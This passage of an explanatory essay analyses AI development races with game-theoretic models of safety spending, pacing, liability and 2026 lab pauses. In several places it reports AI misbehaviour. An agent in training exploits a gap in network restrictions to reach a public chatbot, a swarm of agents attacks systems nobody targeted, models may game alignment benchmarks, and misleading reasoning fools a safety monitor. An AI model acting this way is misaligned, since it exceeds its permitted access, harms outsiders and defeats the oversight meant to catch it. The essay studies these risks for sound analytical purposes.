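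Alignment work also becomes more valuable. If one lab halves its chance of building a misaligned system, the joint risk falls by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and by 4.1 in the second. A lab that judged alignment work by its immediate benefit might delay it until the models were much more dangerous, and there could then be too little time to finish the research.

The limits on capability may not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

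### What would tell these accounts apart

Giving the same tests to several labs' models would show whether their failures coincide. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 of 1,000 test situations. If their failures are unrelated, about 10 situations should make both misbehave. If the failures have a common cause, the overlap could be as high as 100. A large overlap might only mean that some situations would confuse almost any model, so researchers would also need to check whether training that fixes the problem at one lab fixes it at another. If each lab needs a different fix, that would suggest the failures are independent.

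METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards such comparisons. It describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic has also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, which other labs could use to test whether their own models reason in the same biased way.

Good results on ordinary tests are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. If every lab's model passes, the models might all be aligned, or they might all have learned to game the tests in the same way. Passing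 results across labs are better evidence when the labs use different tests and the models have not trained on anything similar.

The best-shot account needs a different kind of test. One lab could deliberately train a misaligned model, and another lab's system could try to detect and contain it without seeing its reasoning or knowing what to look for. It would be encouraging if the defender still succeeded when the misaligned model was equally capable. If the same misleading reasoning fooled defenders from several labs, as it fooled Anthropic's monitor, using more defenders would add little protection.

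## How a race for the lead changes spending on safety

In the models so far, safety effort costs a lab money. In a race it also slows the lab down, because staff and computing power used to test one model can't be used to build the next. Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of beating its rival to a prize worth 100, and a disaster would cost it 200. A round of tests would lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 10 to the lab. But if the delay also cut its chance of winning to 35%, its expected winnings would fall by 15. The lab would therefore skip the tests even if they were free and a disaster would harm nobody else.

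### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on, in which n teams race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

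A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. Against this, its AI is now less likely to work by ε, which matters only if the team wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

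se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often, and so is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The gain in the chance of winning, ε/µ, stays the same however many teams there are.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams cut safety more than strong ones. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must accept a safety level below s − ∆. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − ∆, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most ∆/e, so the leader chooses s = ∆/e and takes almost no precautions when it is barely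 ahead.

The table applies the formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Halving enmity to 0.5 would lower the 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when µ is 10, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and teams know only their own capability. The risk is then 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

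Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in a preliminary draft called *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to the finding that information raises risk, which would be a reason for labs to keep their progress secret. The model behind that finding assumes that the slightest lead wins for certain. When they let luck affect the outcome, they find that public knowledge of teams' progress is often safer than private knowledge. Two teams that discover they are close still cut corners, but teams that discover they are far apart compete less. If customers can easily switch to a better AI model that arrives later, a small lead probably matters little, and the case for secrecy is weak.

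Emery and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk and find that this makes the race more dangerous. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and each team now has a reason to free ride on the other's safety.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

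They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level, and that above it they expect to lose but still race. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

A simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how these results can arise. Each lab puts a share σ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If it finishes first, it causes a disaster with probability σ. The winner gains 1 from success, and every lab loses 1 in a disaster. Labs give more weight to near-term gains and losses than to distant ones.

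Let U be what a lab expects to get from the race. If the lab finishes now, it expects (1 − σ) − σ, or 1 − 2σ. More speed makes that outcome likelier, but finishing also ends a race that was worth U. And because the extra speed comes out of safety, it raises the risk, at a cost of 2σ per unit of speed. The lab therefore adds speed until

1 − 2σ − U = 2σ, so σ = (1 − U)/4.

The less a lab expects to gain from the race, the more risk it takes for speed. In the table, the labs share a fixed pool of resources that would finish the work in a year, on average, if all of it went into speed. They discount the future by 3.3% a year.

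| Labs sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, which is also the chance of disaster | Average time to finish | Each lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 0.60 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.8 years | 0.16 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 years | −0.12 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.3 years | −0.21 |

A lab with no rivals can take its time, but when a lab has a rival, every month it spends on safety is a month in which the rival might win. The critical number of labs here is three, and it would be four if a disaster did each lab half as much harm. With five labs, each has an expected loss of 0.12, but a lab that dropped out while the others carried on would have an expected loss of 0.24.

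Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they lower the risk when there are fewer labs than the critical number and raise it when there are more. The formula for σ suggests why. Extra resources bring the outcome of the race closer, which raises U and makes labs more careful if they expect to gain from the race, but leads them to take more risks if they expect to lose. In the example, doubling every lab's resources lowers the risk from 10% to 7.6% with one lab and from 21.0% to 20.6% with two. It leaves the risk at 25% with three labs and raises it from 28.1% to 28.3% with five. Most of these changes are tiny, so the number of labs matters far more in this example than each lab's resources.

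### Would fewer labs be safer?

These results favour mergers. In the simplified model, going from two labs to one reduces the risk the most, by 11 percentage points, while going from ten to five reduces it by two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds less risk with fewer labs, though it assumes that each lab's computing power stays the same however many labs there are. In its model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is a starting assumption of the model, so the order of these figures is more meaningful than their exact values.

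In the earlier solo paper on developers who might all cross the same unknown threshold, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion. One developer is safest, two are the worst case, and each additional developer makes the race less reckless, at least if the developers fear catastrophe much more than they want to win. In that model, a developer's gain from slightly loosening its restraints is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest.

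The two kinds of model differ on when a lab suffers from its own carelessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it suffers only if it wins, which is less likely in a larger field. In Polborn's, any developer that goes further than the rest raises the risk for everyone, whether or not it wins, so adding developers does little to weaken each one's reason for restraint. The case for merging five labs into two is therefore strong if the danger comes from whichever system wins, but it is weak and may even reverse if the danger comes from the least restrained system anywhere.

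Governments could also enter the race. UChicago Harris reports that a public project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful, and that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Suppose a public lab with as many resources as all the private labs combined joins the simplified race and spends only 10% of its resources on speed. With five private labs, the risk falls from 28% to 23%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the public lab's 26% chance of winning, since the private labs' own risk barely changes. With two private labs, the overall risk falls only from 21% to 19%, because the private labs now expect to gain less and raise their own risk from 21% to 23%.

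Consolidation has drawbacks that these numbers don't include. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the possibility that AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A merger that leaves one company in control of the technology would make that outcome more likely. Customers would lose the lower prices and new products that competition usually brings. The merged lab would still ignore most of the harm to the public, as in the earlier example of labs A, B and C, and it might be powerful enough to resist outside rules.

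Having few labs can also be a sign that firms are holding back so that rivals run the first experiments. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that too few firms may then enter, even if the only goal is to maximize the industry's total profit. It also shows that competing firms may deploy AI too early to get ahead, and that they are more likely to do so when their technologies are more alike.

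### The price of computing power

A government that cannot control the number of labs might still influence what they pay for computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* examined this in 2023. In its model, labs buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. A lab's safety s is its odds of not causing a disaster, and depends on both:

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ),

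where performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. The number θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, and A measures how productive safety work is.

If a lab doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19%, so cheaper computing power makes labs safer. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen by 16%, because the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety spending improves it. In that case, a higher price for computing power would help. For identical labs, the paper finds that a price rise improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

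In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms, whereas here it depends on the technology. Nobody has good estimates of θ for frontier AI, so neither result supports a general tax on computing power.

The 2023 paper also finds that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can make disaster as unlikely as a government wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the lab can use its cheap computing power for safety. In effect, the government ends the race by choosing the winner, which carries the same dangers as a merger. A small subsidy can raise the risk of disaster by bringing a lagging lab close enough to threaten the leader.

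### Races in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 participants. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved that player one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

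The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 but risked losing everything. That risk rose in proportion to the share of the player's choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no such risk.

Participants chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it did not.

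The prize may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe earns 9 from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. One unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, and the expected payoff rises to 99. Playing unsafe in every round would earn only 12 on average. The design therefore rewards a little unsafe play at every level of risk.

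Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead changed direction. Players' positions also depended partly on their earlier choices, so the comparison cannot show that falling behind caused the unsafe choices.

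The risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment tests how a prize tempts people to take risks but leaves out harm to others. Its most useful lesson for labs is probably that people respond more to seeing a rival act recklessly than to being warned how large the risk is.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in the same race and extended it to as many as five players. The models had no common strategy. Even those that chose unsafe development about equally often overall could react quite differently to a rival's move or to falling behind. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall with the number of players.

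Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected payoff, and some chose differently when only the labels on the answers changed. Their play is therefore poor evidence of how companies, or even the same models, would act in a real race.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. RAND has modelled the international race to AGI and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma description, arguing that racing brings smaller benefits than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race too.

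*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple argument for the same conclusion. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligent AI or pause. Winning is worth W, losing to the other side's AI costs W, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides D. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

| | Other side pauses | Other side builds |
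|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the other side builds, building is always better. If the other side pauses, building is better only when q, the chance of losing control, is below W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the harm from losing control. Above that level the game is a stag hunt, in which each side would rather pause if it trusts the other to do the same. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of losing control. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a side that expects the other to pause isn't worried about losing it.

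As in the matching game, an agreement to pause would not need penalties, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. The threshold would be higher if decision-makers valued winning far more than the argument assumes. One commenter objects that they may, for example if they hope that superintelligence will save them from ageing and death.

The argument also assumes that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do, which the rest of the racing literature gives good reason to doubt. A side that builds alone has time to be careful. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and the risk is 12% if both sides build but 5% if only one does. A side that builds while the other pauses expects to gain 0.5, so it would break an agreement to pause. If both build, each expects to lose 1.1, but a side that pauses while the other builds expects to lose 1.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma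 again, even though 12% is above the threshold. Whether labs could trust each other to pause therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI would be if a single developer built it without having to hurry.

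## Slowing development: does the fastest lab set the risk?

A lab can also make a disaster less likely by developing its models more slowly. This is a form of safety effort, and the lab loses revenue and some of its lead by doing it. How much slowing down reduces the risk depends on whether the danger comes only from the most capable system anyone has built or from every lab's work.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 75% if three equally capable labs all develop at full speed, and 6% if all three slow down sharply. The table shows the risk when only some of them slow down.

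| Labs that slow down | Risk if the most capable lab sets it | Risk if the labs' hazards add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One | 75% | 61% |
| Two | 75% | 40% |
| All three | 6% | 6% |

In the middle column, restraint is a weakest-link good because the least restrained lab determines how far capabilities advance. The last column follows the independent-failures rule, so each lab that slows down helps, though the third lab to do so helps more than twice as much as the first. Two economic models from autumn 2026 start from these different assumptions.

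### A frontier that outruns safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full-speed development. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. Its chance per unit of time, the hazard, may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

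In this model, the less advanced firm adds nothing to the danger until it takes the lead, however fast it moves. If the leader pauses when the frontier is already above the threshold, existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10% a year. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed, the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two simple comparisons then give the paper's main result.

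In the first case, two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They can either pace together, advancing only as fast as the threshold, or race together. Racing gives each firm an extra half-year of progress every year, which adds 5 percentage points to its profit growth, half the difference between 20% and 10%. Both firms therefore prefer pacing if the hazard is above 5% a year.

A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens still gains from slowing down if the hazard is above 10% a year. Slowing to the threshold's pace reduces the leader's profit growth by 10 percentage points (half of 20%), but nobody faces any danger until the rival catches up.

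In general, suppose full-speed progress raises the growth of a firm's own profit by α and lowers the growth of its rival's profit by β, and the threshold rises at a fraction g of full speed. The two cutoffs are then (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The table values each outcome in years of a firm's current profit, with the firms starting tied at the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value to each firm if both pace | Value to each firm if both race | Equilibrium |
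|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10.0 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 8% a year | 10.0 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 10.0 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

At 2%, racing is better for both firms, so they aren't failing to cooperate. The public still faces an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. Firms that also counted the public's losses would be more willing to slow down.

### Why both outcomes can last

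The middle range has several equilibria, as one would expect of a weakest-link good. Both firms would prefer that both pace, just as all the players in the matching game would prefer that everyone choose 7. But if the firms are level, one firm's slowdown doesn't move the frontier, so the danger stays the same. If one firm leads, its slowdown increases safety only until the other catches up, and whether it was worth it depends on what happens then.

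*Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyzes a case with a small leader. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader does best to slow down and wait for it. If the rival will keep racing, waiting lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5%. That loss is enough to make the leader race from the start, so both firms end up in a race that neither wants.

The threat that both firms will race forever if either speeds up can help keep them pacing. But the paper proves that this threat sustains permanent pacing only where the firms already prefer pacing together to racing together. At a hazard of 2% they don't, so a return to racing would not punish them.

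Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. Suppose the hazard is 8% and two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold. They will pause for up to 2.3 years to let safety research catch up. If catching up would take longer, they race on even in the pacing equilibrium, because by pausing they would give up years of growth while still facing the existing danger. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to keep if the firms make it early.

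Faster safety research also favours pacing. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, and a hazard of 8% would leave only pacing. This result depends on the hazard jumping to 8% as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. The earlier finding, that racing can persist even when safety research is very fast, applies when the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually.

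### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. The paper models this as a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to produce profit and danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead because both then race at the same speed. In the example, a one-year lag allows a lead worth half a year of full-speed work.

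| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 1.0 year |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 8% a year | 8.2 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

These lags look long, but AI profits may respond to progress much faster than in the example. If every rate in it were ten times as large, the cutoffs would be 50% and 100% a year, and the one-year lag would shrink to about five weeks.

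Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. The evaluators' findings would have to reach the rival, since a secret report to the inspected firm's board would not shorten the lag. The model has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research by spending more on it. With more firms, each would have to trust several rivals, which was much harder for players in the matching experiments.

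### When every lab adds its own hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead assumes that the labs' hazards add up, so a lab behind the leader still adds danger. The paper covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of three labs chooses once what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Each also puts 5% into safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower research reduces the danger because labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also increases the danger because they spend more months running systems that might go wrong.

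Racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that would be best for the three labs jointly nearly halts capability research, cutting its share of computing power to 0.06%. This stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If the common rule could delay completion by at most a year, it could lower the risk only to 47%.

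Two forces make labs go faster than they would under the common rule. A lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and it competes for a prize that tends to go to whoever finishes early. The paper measures each force by how much the total hazard must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. Counting only a third of the hazard raises this to 0.75%. Competing for the prize raises it to 8.3%.

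### How much of the race is about the prize

To find out how much each force contributes, the paper removes them one at a time.

| Case | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Finishing early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
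| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the contest for the prize is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction achieved under the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

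The order of removal matters so much because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much total hazard for the same gain, and the contest makes the gain from speed large. Removing either force alone achieves most of the reduction in risk, so the 91% is not a measure of the contest's share of the blame. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second and 44% on average, so the externality has the larger average share.

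The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and that labs discount the future at 3% a year. It then sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose the assumed 50%. The paper therefore assumes the speed of the race, and its result of 69 months depends on all these assumptions. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of contest would make labs choose 50%.

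The benefit of delay also depends on how fast safety knowledge accumulates. If labs learned nothing about safety in the extra months, slowing down would increase the risk, and even the common rule would not call for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about the 2023 calls for a pause, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about today's dangers. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

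### What one lab, an audit or open publication can do

When one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the lab's own restraint, since the risk would fall to 61% even if its rivals didn't react.

Rivals may not react so helpfully. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a small slowdown by one of three labs makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not, and speed up if it is worth less. A voluntary agreement to use the 0.06% share would also fail, because each lab would gain by returning to a faster pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about voluntary pacing, largely because its firms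 can watch each other and respond. The labs in *Prizes* choose only once, so none can punish another for speeding up.

The paper also applies its results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. It concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. The audits could still lower risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research and none into serving customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share.

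A fall from 75% to 54% is still slightly larger than the fall one lab achieves through extreme restraint, so the audits have some value. The verdict applies only to the accord's effect on speed. Audits might also help slow development if they showed rivals how far each lab's internal models had advanced, because hidden progress makes pacing hard to sustain in the two-firm model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

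In this model, open source would slow research to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. The externality would also disappear. One lab's extra research would bring the shared finishing date forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much hazard, so the lab would face the same trade-off as the industry.

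Real releases are far from this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start during the delay, and it may withhold its best findings. Foreign rivals can read what it does publish. The paper also considers only the danger of misalignment, not the danger that people might misuse what labs publish. Its result is best read as an explanation of what drives the race, and it gives little support to releasing the weights of dangerous models.

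### When a shared disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about rivals who are ready to deploy a very powerful AI system. The model has two players, with the United States and China in mind. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is, the first to deploy gets its value V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose D. Deployment costs I. The payoffs are

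first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80%, V is 20, D is 100 and I is 10. The first to deploy expects to lose 14 and the other expects to lose 20, so each wants to be first. With π, D and I unchanged, a player will deploy once the AI is worth 12.5, but expects to gain overall only if it is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D were 1,000, a player would still deploy at 12.5 but would expect to gain overall only above 262.5.

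The problem gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, it expects going first to cut the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. With D at 100, that reduction alone is worth the whole cost of deployment. Greater fear of disaster therefore makes such a player more eager to go first.

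The cancellation holds only if a player who waits faces exactly the same risk as one who acts. Suppose instead that waiting gives both sides time for more safety work, and the rival eventually deploys a system that is 90% likely to be safe. The player who waits then expects to lose 10, instead of the 14 it would expect to lose by deploying now. A worse disaster would make waiting even more attractive. A leader's pause works this way in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the rival needs time to catch up.

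Tan accepts part of this point. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from ready, the leader can be careful. Near the end of the race, however, the same monitoring could panic the trailing side into deploying an unsafe system first. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a severe enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. Tan says the results differ because the players in that model decide whether to start a race, while those in Tan's model are already in one.

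Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to be first. If the loser received 40% of the AI's value, the players in the example would not deploy until the AI was worth 62.5, the value at which they would jointly break even. Competition for the prize is also the main reason labs move fast in the three-lab model when the risk is high, so the case for making victory less decisive doesn't depend only on the cancellation.

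### The calls and pauses of 2026

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. His essay proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, limits on speed that companies in democratic countries would agree on with government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Starting there makes sense in the two-firm model, because labs that cannot see each other's progress will struggle to keep any agreement about speed.

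In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race. The strength of this objection depends on the form of the slowdown. An equal speed limit for everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, whereas in the two-firm model's pacing equilibrium, the leader would make a real sacrifice by waiting while its rival catches up.

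OpenAI has twice halted development of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the first halt followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes the incident that led to the second halt. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that this could not happen. OpenAI said in November that the pause had ended on 1 October.

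OpenAI's halt covered only internal development, and ChatGPT stayed available, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The halt therefore disrupted the business less than a company-wide slowdown would have. The same report says that Anthropic, after its own incidents, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Both companies were responding to dangers in their own systems, which makes sense if each lab adds its own hazard. These pauses are weak evidence that a lab would hold back because a rival had done so, or accept a long delay when nothing had gone wrong.

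At the end of November, Anthropic unilaterally slowed down slightly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and concedes that a leading company's position "also accelerates the field".

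Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In Häggström's optimistic case, Anthropic's models go through six more generations once AI is fully improving itself, so a 14-day wait in each generation would add 12 weeks, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. If the law required these waits, they would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which remain free to put new models to work at once. However, Condon reports that President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

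## Fines, liability and insurance

The Trump administration has been more willing to make AI companies pay for harm than to slow them down. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

Liability can make a lab count losses it would otherwise ignore. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Varian found that which rule to choose depends on how efforts combine.

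### Charging one lab

Labs A, B and C value safety at 20, 10 and 4, the public values it at 966, and a unit of effort costs each lab 1. Suppose a lab must pay a penalty f if a disaster happens. Its expected payoff is then

P(F)v − [1 − P(F)]f − cx = P(F)(v + f) − f − cx.

A penalty of f affects the lab's choice exactly as if safety were worth f more to it. Under total effort, a penalty of 980 on A, equal to everyone else's losses, makes A act as if safety were worth 1,000. A then supplies 6.9 units, which lowers the chance of disaster to the social optimum of 0.1%. B and C need no penalty, because A's effort alone is enough to reach the optimum.

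When labs' costs differ, Varian's rule is to make the lab with the lowest cost of effort pay for the harm to others. If B's unit cost is 0.6, a penalty of 990 on B leads it to spend 4.5 and leaves a risk of 0.06%. Penalizing A instead leads A to spend 6.9 and leaves a risk of 0.1%. But B has an incentive to hide its cheap method, because its payoff is 10.0 if A faces the penalty and 4.9 if B does.

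A government could charge each of the three labs for the harm a disaster does to everyone else, and it would then not need to find out which lab can do safety work most cheaply. Under total effort, that lab would still do all the work. But the penalties for a disaster that cost 1,000 would total 2,966.

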